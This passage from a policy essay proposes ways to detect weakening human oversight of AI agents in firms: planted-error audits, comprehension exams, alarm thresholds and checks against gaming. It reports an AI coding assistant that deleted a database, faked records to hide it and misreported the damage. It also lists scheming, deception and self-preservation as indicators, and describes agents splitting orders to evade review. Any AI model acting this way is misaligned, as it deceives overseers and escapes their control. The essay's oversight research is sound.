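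A long review may involve very little scrutiny. A director can leave a file open all afternoon, and a committee can spend two hours on a presentation without questioning any of the figures. Review can also take longer because reviewers are overloaded. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to completion, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of each change. The AI-written changes also drew slightly more comments, so reviewers may have spent some of the extra time on scrutiny.

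Very short review times are more informative than long ones. A 20-page contract has about 10,000 words, which take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If everyone involved spent a combined four minutes on it, nobody read it all. But a recorded time of 40 minutes doesn't show that anyone read any of it. A company could therefore report what share of its major decisions were approved faster than anyone could have read the file. A rise in that share wouldn't prove that the decisions were bad, but it would be a reason to examine them.

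### Planting errors

The most direct way to distinguish sound delegation from rubber-stamping is to send reviewers proposals that they should reject. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this for people who oversee AI. In a company, an outside auditor could run the test like this:

1. Write realistic proposals with one serious error each, such as a doubled price or a payment to the wrong account.
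2. Mix them in with real proposals, without telling the reviewers which are which.
3. Record which ones the reviewers catch.
4. Cancel any that they approve before money moves.
5. Count how many sound proposals the reviewers reject.

The last step is necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Suppose one team takes two minutes per decision and misses 1 of 30 planted errors, while another takes 45 minutes and misses 12. The second team would look better in the review log, but the first is much better at catching errors.

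A perfect score on a small test is less reassuring than it sounds. If reviewers miss a fraction *m* of errors, the chance that they miss none in *n* tests is

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

With a true miss rate of 10 percent, reviewers would still get through 30 tests without a miss about 4 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent standard therefore can't rule out a miss rate just below 10 percent. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests:

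| Planted errors, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company with 60 major decisions a week might tolerate three planted errors among them. At that rate, it would run 30 tests in ten weeks but need almost two years to run 300. If agents doubled the number of decisions every four months, the early results would be out of date long before then. A regulator could get a faster answer for a whole industry by running three tests at each of 100 companies, although it might miss a few companies with terrible reviewers.

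The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. Reviewers who spot wrong account numbers may still miss that an AI system has left the best supplier off the list. Reviewers who know that tests are happening may also read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The measured miss rate would then understate the rate at companies that don't run such tests, but the extra care is also a good reason to run them.

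A reply to the forum post points out that oversight can fail even when reviewers spot the problem. They may stay silent because they fear legal liability, or the company may respond too slowly, for example by sending a payment before anyone reads the reviewer's warning. An auditor should therefore also measure how long the company takes to stop a proposal after someone flags it.

Chan and colleagues propose a related test for companies that develop AI, which involves telling an AI system to sabotage research, for instance by manipulating test results, and measuring how often the company's oversight catches it. The test has to run in a copy of the company's systems to avoid real damage, which makes it less realistic. It also measures automated monitoring and human review together, so a company could score well even if its human reviewers notice nothing.

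### Asking people to explain their decisions

Someone can spot a wrong account number without understanding the deal. Bodkin and colleagues want to test understanding directly with a "comprehension audit", which resembles an oral exam. Auditors choose a piece of AI research, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, those people have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

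At least one of the people has to know each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues also want a ban on punishing individuals, because punishment would give people more reason to hide what they don't know.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If people don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is 5 percent, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. Finding one failure shows only that the problem exists. Estimating how common it is takes more audits, as with planted errors.

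No company has yet had auditors grade how well people explain their decisions, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grades. The method could also work outside AI research. For example, an auditor might ask a purchasing director why one supplier beat the others and what would have changed the decision, and give a low grade to an answer like "The system ranked it first."

### Four measures from AI research

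Four of Chan and colleagues' other measures would suit major decisions at almost any company, and none requires planting errors or holding exams.

One way to measure this is to survey managers about how they used AI in high-stakes decisions. Each time they approved something important, they would say whether AI had suggested the options, provided the analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they had overseen it. These questions would be easy to add to an existing approval form. The answers would be subjective, though, and managers who wanted to look indispensable could understate AI's role.

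Time tracking would show how researchers divide their day between their own work, directing AI and reviewing its output. Software could sort their screen activity into these categories automatically. If AI output tripled while review time stayed the same, the company would know, without logging each decision, that output was getting less review time on average. But the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking, and employees may object to having their screens monitored.

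For the third measure, a company would take a random sample of finished AI work and record who reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. This comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, because it shows which defects reviewers missed. It also takes the most work, since people often disagree about what counts as a defect in anything more complicated than code.

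Comparing defects in carefully reviewed and unreviewed proposals could make careful review look useless even when it works. Managers may send the riskiest proposals for careful review, and those may still have more defects afterward than the unreviewed ones. Defects in unreviewed proposals may also go unnoticed because nobody looked for them. A company could avoid both problems by choosing some proposals at random for careful review and later inspecting all proposals, reviewed or not, equally closely.

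Finally, a permission list shows what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including none. A company might let its agents spend up to $10,000 freely, require a manager to review larger purchases afterwards, and require advance approval above $1 million. If it raised the first limit to $100,000, the list would change before the agents had bought anything under the new limit. It is therefore the only one of the four measures that could change before human review declines. But it doesn't show whether the remaining approvals involve careful review, which Cigna's requirement for a doctor's signature didn't guarantee.

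Chan and colleagues recommend starting with the permission list, the survey and time tracking, but they rate the survey's feasibility as only low to moderate because companies first have to agree on which decisions are high-stakes.

### Who holds the data

Almost all of this information belongs to the companies making the decisions. Board minutes usually record that directors approved a proposal, but not whether they read it. Suppliers of approval software could measure reading times for thousands of customers, and AI companies can see how often users of their products let agents act without approval. Neither group has much reason to publish figures that might embarrass its customers.

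He and colleagues got their data only by keeping the company anonymous, and they can't share the records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the survey on high-stakes decisions confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would protect company secrets, but an industry total could look healthy even if one large company had stopped reviewing any of its decisions.

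AI companies may be the first to admit outside evaluators. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to engaging independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment covers whether staff understand the work, but evaluators with that access could test it. In other industries, financial auditors would be a natural choice to plant errors to test reviewers, because they already examine how companies approve spending.

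### How the measures score

| | Review time | Miss rate on planted errors | Permission list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | On the minutes, but not on which decisions are major | Mostly, if they plant equally difficult errors | Mostly, once they agree which actions to list |
| Who holds the data? | The company and its software suppliers | Whoever runs the test, with the company's permission | The company |
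| How late does it arrive? | The same day inside the company, and whenever it reports outside | Weeks to months for 30 tests, and up to two years for 300 | The day permissions change, if the company reports it |
| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Almost for free, by leaving files open | Cheaply if someone warns the reviewers, but otherwise not | Cheaply, by requiring approvals that nobody takes seriously |
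| Does it change only when control falls? | No, review time also falls when people delegate sensibly | No, it also rises when the planted errors get harder | No, a company may give more freedom to AI that has proved reliable |

The share of planted errors that reviewers miss is the best evidence of whether they are rubber-stamping decisions, but each test takes effort and reviewers' time. An auditor can use the review log to decide which teams to test. For example, half of the planted errors could go to teams that approve decisions faster than anyone could read the files. The other half should go to teams chosen at random, because managers will leave their files open longer once they learn that quick approvals lead to tests.

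## Setting alarm levels and combining the indicators

If purchasing managers miss 12 percent of planted errors one year and 20 percent the next, somebody has to decide whether that is bad enough to act on. This is easier to decide beforehand, when no particular company or minister has anything to lose. To turn a series of figures into a warning, a government needs a baseline, an alarm level, a named body that must respond, and a rule for ending the alert.

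### Borrowing from recessions and banks

Economists have designed rules like this for recessions. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm (2019) proposed that the US government automatically send people money when unemployment jumps. According to The Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months.

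Bank supervisors use a looser rule. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains when countries should make banks hold extra capital because lending is growing dangerously fast. The last column of this table shows what a similar rule for rubber-stamping might look like, with made-up numbers:

| | Sahm's payments | Extra bank capital | Rubber-stamping |
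|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Lowest unemployment rate of the past 12 months | Long-run trend of private credit as a share of GDP | Share of planted errors missed in the first year of tests |
| Alarm level | 0.5 points above | 2 points above, as a guide | 10 points above |
| Who responds | The agencies that pay benefits | An authority that each country chooses | The industry's regulator |
| Response | Yearly payments | Up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets | More audits and lower spending limits for AI agents |
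| Standing down | From the third year, once unemployment is within 2 points of its level at the first payment | When risks recede or banks need the capital to absorb losses | After two rounds of tests close to the baseline |

A baseline that moves with the data can hide slow change. Suppose the share of errors that reviewers miss rises by 4 percentage points every year. An alarm that requires a 10-point rise from one year to the next would never go off, even after the share had climbed from 10 to 50 percent. A fixed baseline would catch this, but ordinary growth would eventually set off the alarm too, which is the problem with the percentile rule in Stanford's tracker. It therefore makes sense to use both. A few alarm levels, such as RAND's suggested minimum of human participation in high-stakes decisions, need no baseline.

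A share can also rise because the total shrinks. The Basel Committee warns that the ratio of credit to GDP may rise only because GDP has fallen. Similarly, if AI agents kept trading $1 billion with one another while a recession cut the economy's total transactions from $100 billion to $80 billion, their share would rise from 1 to 1.25 percent.

Deciding when to lift emergency limits is harder in an automated economy than in a recession. *Automatic Stabilizers* (Dynan and Elmendorf 2025) models payments that stop when unemployment falls below 5 percent, which it usually does eventually. The share of transactions between AI agents may never fall once it has risen. A regulator that waited for it to fall could keep emergency limits in place forever, so the rule for lifting them should depend on whether oversight has recovered.

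The timing of bank rules would also have to change for AI-run firms. Countries announce increases in the capital requirement up to 12 months ahead because banks need time to raise capital, and they make reductions at once so that banks can use the capital immediately in a crisis. A regulator of AI-run firms would usually want to tighten limits quickly and loosen them slowly, since agents could sign many contracts during a year's notice.

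Sahm's payments would start automatically, whereas the Basel Committee expects authorities to use judgment and explain their decisions. An automatic rule is hard for a nervous government to ignore, but it can't allow for an obvious error in the data. A sensible compromise would start audits automatically and leave expensive measures to judgment, with a deadline for the decision.

### Indications and warning

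Intelligence agencies have more experience with events that nobody can observe directly. They use a method called indications and warning, which Grabo, a US warning analyst for about three decades, describes in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). Analysts list steps that a country would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists. They call each step an indicator, and they call evidence that the country is taking it an indication.

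Checking off items on an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will", in Grabo's words, because a warning also has to reach someone who can act and convince them to do so. US forces in Korea detected Chinese troops in October 1950, and on November 15 an intelligence committee in Washington gave substantial warning that China might intervene on a large scale. Nobody ordered the advancing US and allied forces to halt or prepare defenses, and the main Chinese offensive began on November 26. A regulator with excellent data on AI-run firms could fail in the same way if no one had to read its reports.

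Grabo recommends a chronology that lists events by the date they happened rather than the date the news arrived. Suppose a retailer gave its agents new spending powers in January and its payments to other agents jumped in February, but the payment data only came out in November. An analyst who lists the jump under February will see it one month after the new powers instead of ten, and is more likely to notice that the two may be connected.

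A quiet period can also be misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May and waited there for over three months. An analyst who looked only for new movements might have thought the danger was passing. Similarly, permission lists at large companies could stop changing because the companies' agents already had permission to do nearly everything.

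The comparison is limited because Grabo's method depends on an adversary deciding to attack and preparing for it. Firms could drift away from human oversight without anyone deciding to bring that about, so there might be no preparations for analysts to detect.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. It lists seven indicators, all of which concern how AI systems behave:

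| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out |
| Self-preserving behavior | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or help beyond what it is allowed |
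| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becomes less reliable or safe in use |

Unlike economic series, these indicators provide evidence about whether the records behind those series are true. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. If a purchasing agent did the same to its approval log, a regulator could receive perfect review data from a company that had lost control of its purchasing.

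They can also reveal failures inside a single organization, which are usually far too small to affect national statistics. If several hundred agents broke out of a security test at one company and attacked another company's servers, economy-wide series on energy, payments or jobs would probably show no sign of it that month.

However, monitoring needs other evidence as well as the behavioral indicators, which provide little information about scale. They also don't cover the case in which every AI system does what its owner asks and people still lose track of what the economy is doing, which was central to Critch's disagreement with Christiano.

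Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine their indicators into warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviors. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control no longer work. The scale also marks the point beyond which people can't restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

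A rise from level 2 to level 3 may only mean that people are using more AI. If use grew tenfold and the rate of incidents stayed the same, two incidents a year would become twenty. Reporting incidents per million hours of agent activity as well would help, although a high enough number of serious incidents is bad however low the rate. The scale doesn't assign a response to each level, and the report takes no position on the current level. The report acknowledges that systems may already be in use on a large scale by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

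### Allowing for old data and slow decisions

An alarm level has to allow for everything that happens between the period a figure describes and the day a remedy takes effect. Suppose the odds that a transaction is between two agents double every four months. Odds are the share of such transactions divided by the share of all others, so a share of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. Odds are more convenient here because they can keep doubling, unlike a share, which can't exceed 100 percent.

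*odds now = odds in the published figure × 2^(months since then ÷ 4)*

If the published figure is 1 percent and is nine months old, the odds have since grown 4.8-fold, and the share is now about 4.6 percent. If a government then spends a year deciding how to respond to the 1 percent figure, the odds grow another eightfold, and the share reaches about 28 percent.

It is therefore better to work backward. Someone first has to estimate the share at which correction becomes hard, then reduce the odds by as many doublings as will fit into the delay. If the data are nine months old, a decision takes 12 months and firms get six months to comply, the total delay is 27 months. These would be the alarm levels for the published figure:

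| Share at which correction becomes hard | Odds double every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 17% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 28% | 46% |

Nobody has established the share at which correction becomes hard, and it may depend more on which transactions agents control than on how many. The rate of doubling is also an assumption. The alarm level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 46 percent, which is a good reason not to rely on this indicator alone.

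Measurement error makes the low alarm levels even less useful. Hodge's estimates of the agents' share of x402 spending ranged from 0.6 to 7.5 percent. If the odds double every four months, the share would take 15 months to rise from the lower figure to the higher, so an analyst couldn't tell whether the alarm level was more than a year away or had passed long ago.

Governments can do more about the delay. If correction becomes hard at 50 percent and the odds double every four months, the alarm level is 0.9 percent with the full 27-month delay. Using data that are one month old instead of nine raises the level to 3.6 percent. If officials instead keep the older data but agree on the response beforehand and need only a month to confirm it, the level rises to 5.9 percent. With both improvements, the alarm level is 20 percent, which is high enough to measure and much less likely to cause a needless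 intervention.

Intervening late can be worse than not intervening. Coudert and Idier (2017) want warnings of banking crises one to three years ahead, because forcing banks to raise capital just before a crisis would make it worse. Shutting down automated suppliers could do similar harm once hospitals and supermarkets had no other source of supplies.

### How often several indicators give false alarms

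Suppose a government watches four indicators, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm in any year. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

*1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent*

so the government would face a false alarm about once every five years. If it responds only when at least two indicators cross their alarm levels in the same year, the chance falls to

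*1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.4 percent*

Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent under the first rule and 13 percent under the second.

Requiring two alarms also misses more real problems. If each indicator had a 60 percent chance of going off when people really were losing control, at least one of the four would go off 97 percent of the time, but two or more would go off only 82 percent of the time. The second alarm might also come months after the first.

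The indicators aren't really independent, because one cause can affect several of them. An investment boom would raise data centers' energy use, robot shipments, capital's share of income and perhaps payments between agents, whether or not human oversight was getting worse. Suppose a boom happens in one year out of ten. In a boom year, each indicator has a 32 percent chance of giving a false alarm, and in other years only 2 percent:

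| | Any indicator | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent indicators | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Indicators that share a boom | 14.8% | 4.0% |

Each indicator still gives a false alarm in 5 percent of years on average, but false alarms now tend to occur in the same years. This almost triples the chance of two in one year, and in a boom year that chance is 38 percent. If the four indicators always moved together, the chance would be 5 percent, the same as for a single indicator, so requiring two alarms would not reduce false alarms.

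A government should therefore count indicators that depend on investment as a single alarm, and require the second alarm to come from an indicator that doesn't, such as tests with planted errors. The same applies to indicators that share a source of information. Grabo points out that newspapers often report what officials have told them, so a press report that matches secret data may not be independent confirmation. Similarly, two dashboards that both use the IEA's energy estimates would provide only one piece of evidence.

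The false alarm rates are guesses. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* explains that many models failed to predict new crises because researchers had chosen the indicators to fit past crises. An automated economy doesn't even have a past crisis to fit. A regulator could at least run its alarm rules for a few years without acting on them, record every alarm, and investigate what caused it.

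### Reading the indicators together

The number of alarms matters less than which indicators are moving. Here, review quality means the share of planted errors that reviewers catch:

| Energy use | Agent payments | Review quality | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady | AI is doing more work, and people may be keeping up | Whether the tests cover the firms that are growing |
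| Steady | Steady | Falling | People are approving decisions with less care | Whether the planted errors got harder |
| Rising | Rising | Falling | The oversight gap is probably widening | Which agents recently got new permissions |
| Steady | Rising sharply | Steady | Operators may be paying themselves | Whether the money reaches unrelated sellers |

Falling review quality on its own is more worrying than a boom in energy use and agent payments while review quality holds steady. A boom has many harmless explanations, but there are fewer when reviewers stop catching errors they used to catch, such as a doubled price. Review quality can also fall at a company that isn't using any more AI than before.

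Steady review quality is reassuring only if the measure gives enough weight to the firms that handle the most agent payments. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 firms. Fifty of them account for 60 percent of agent payments and miss 40 percent of planted errors, while the other 950 miss 8 percent. The average miss rate across firms is 9.6 percent, which seems acceptable, but weighted by agent payments it is 27 percent. The regulator should report both rates, since a few firms could make most of the economy's automated decisions.

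Combining the evidence formally helps to show which indicators deserve attention. If the indicators are independent once one knows whether people are losing control, the calculation is

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of first indicator × likelihood ratio of second*

An indicator's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it moves when humans are losing control than when they aren't. If a fall in review quality has already raised the probability that humans are losing control to 40 percent, a rise in AI adoption with a ratio of 1.06 raises it only to about 41 percent, however steep the rise looks on a chart.

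### Gaming

Once a regulator judges firms by an indicator, the firms have a reason to change the indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. AI can make the problem worse because it may find such shortcuts without anyone asking it to cheat. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with its users because this earns high satisfaction scores. An agent rewarded for closing deals quickly might learn to keep every order just small enough to avoid review.

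If a company must review orders above $1 million, a regulator can check whether its agents are evading review by counting the orders on either side of the limit. Suppose there used to be about 20 a month between $900,000 and $1 million and about 20 between $1 million and $1.1 million. If there are now 60 just below the limit and five just above it, the agents are probably splitting or shrinking orders.

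It also helps to compare an indicator that affects firms with one that doesn't. If recorded review times rise from 30 to 45 minutes after the regulator sets a target, but reviewers still miss a fifth of planted errors, they are probably just leaving files open longer. The regulator should publish its alarm levels so that everyone can hold it to them, but keep secret which firms it will test and when. The European Systemic Risk Board, or ESRB (2014), tells bank authorities to periodically reassess the indicators they rely on most. Reassessment matters even more for indicators that firms are trying to game.

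Firms could also move their agents to a country with looser rules. The Basel Committee limits this for banks by basing the extra capital on where the borrower is, so a foreign bank that lends to borrowers in a booming country has to meet that country's requirement. A country could likewise apply its limits to any agent that buys or sells there, wherever the agent runs, though it would need other countries' help to enforce them.

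Governments also have reasons to game the indicators. A minister who had promised growth might change the definition of "major decision" to avoid triggering an alarm. A simple safeguard is to require the statistical office to publish the old and new versions of the indicator side by side for at least a year.

### When to act on a weak signal

A government that waits for clear proof may act too late. Grabo describes a later study that applied Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculation with likelihood ratios, to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against the Soviet Union placing strategic missiles in Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, they were even. The US discovered the missiles about a week later, before the evidence had made their presence more likely than not.

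How likely a problem has to be before a government acts depends on what the action costs and how much good it would do. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises (2013)* makes a similar point about judging indicators by the decision that policymakers face, while accepting that the costs and benefits are hard to estimate. In the simplest case, acting is worthwhile if

*probability of the problem > cost of acting ÷ (harm × share of the harm that acting would prevent)*

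Suppose a loss of control would do $100 billion of harm. Extra audits that cost $50 million and would prevent a tenth of that harm are worthwhile if the probability of losing control is above 0.5 percent. Suspending agents' authority to sign contracts might cost $20 billion and prevent half the harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40 percent. If the government waited a year and the suspension could then prevent only a fifth of the harm, suspending would not be worthwhile at any probability. The harm in Critch's scenario would be far greater, so even a small chance of preventing it could justify a high cost.

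Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make AI loss of control a national security priority. This is a strong reason to watch closely and prepare. It doesn't by itself justify any particular restriction, because an expensive restriction that wouldn't work is wasteful however likely the worst case is.

If automated firms supply cheap medicine and housing, restricting them needlessly will make some people poorer or sicker. Repeated false alarms also lead officials to ignore later warnings. After a real failure, officials may instead become too easily alarmed. When the invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised US officials, many became convinced that Romania might be next, despite almost no evidence of Soviet troops gathering on its border. The first serious failure of an AI-run firm could make weak evidence about every other firm look alarming,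 so it would be wise to set the alarm levels before then.

One indicator above its alarm level should be enough to start audits and faster reporting, because these cost little and can quickly show whether the alarm was false. A second alarm with a different cause could justify temporary limits on what agents may do in the firms concerned. Broader restrictions should require direct evidence, such as failed tests at several large companies.

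Some protection should be in place before any alarm goes off. According to the Basel Committee (2024), more and more countries make banks hold some of the extra capital even when risks are neither low nor high, so that it is available if a crisis comes without warning. The equivalent for automated firms would be to keep enough trained people and manual controls to run ports, power grids and food suppliers without AI for a few weeks. This would cost money every year, but automation could go further before correction became hard, which would give people more time to respond to every other warning.
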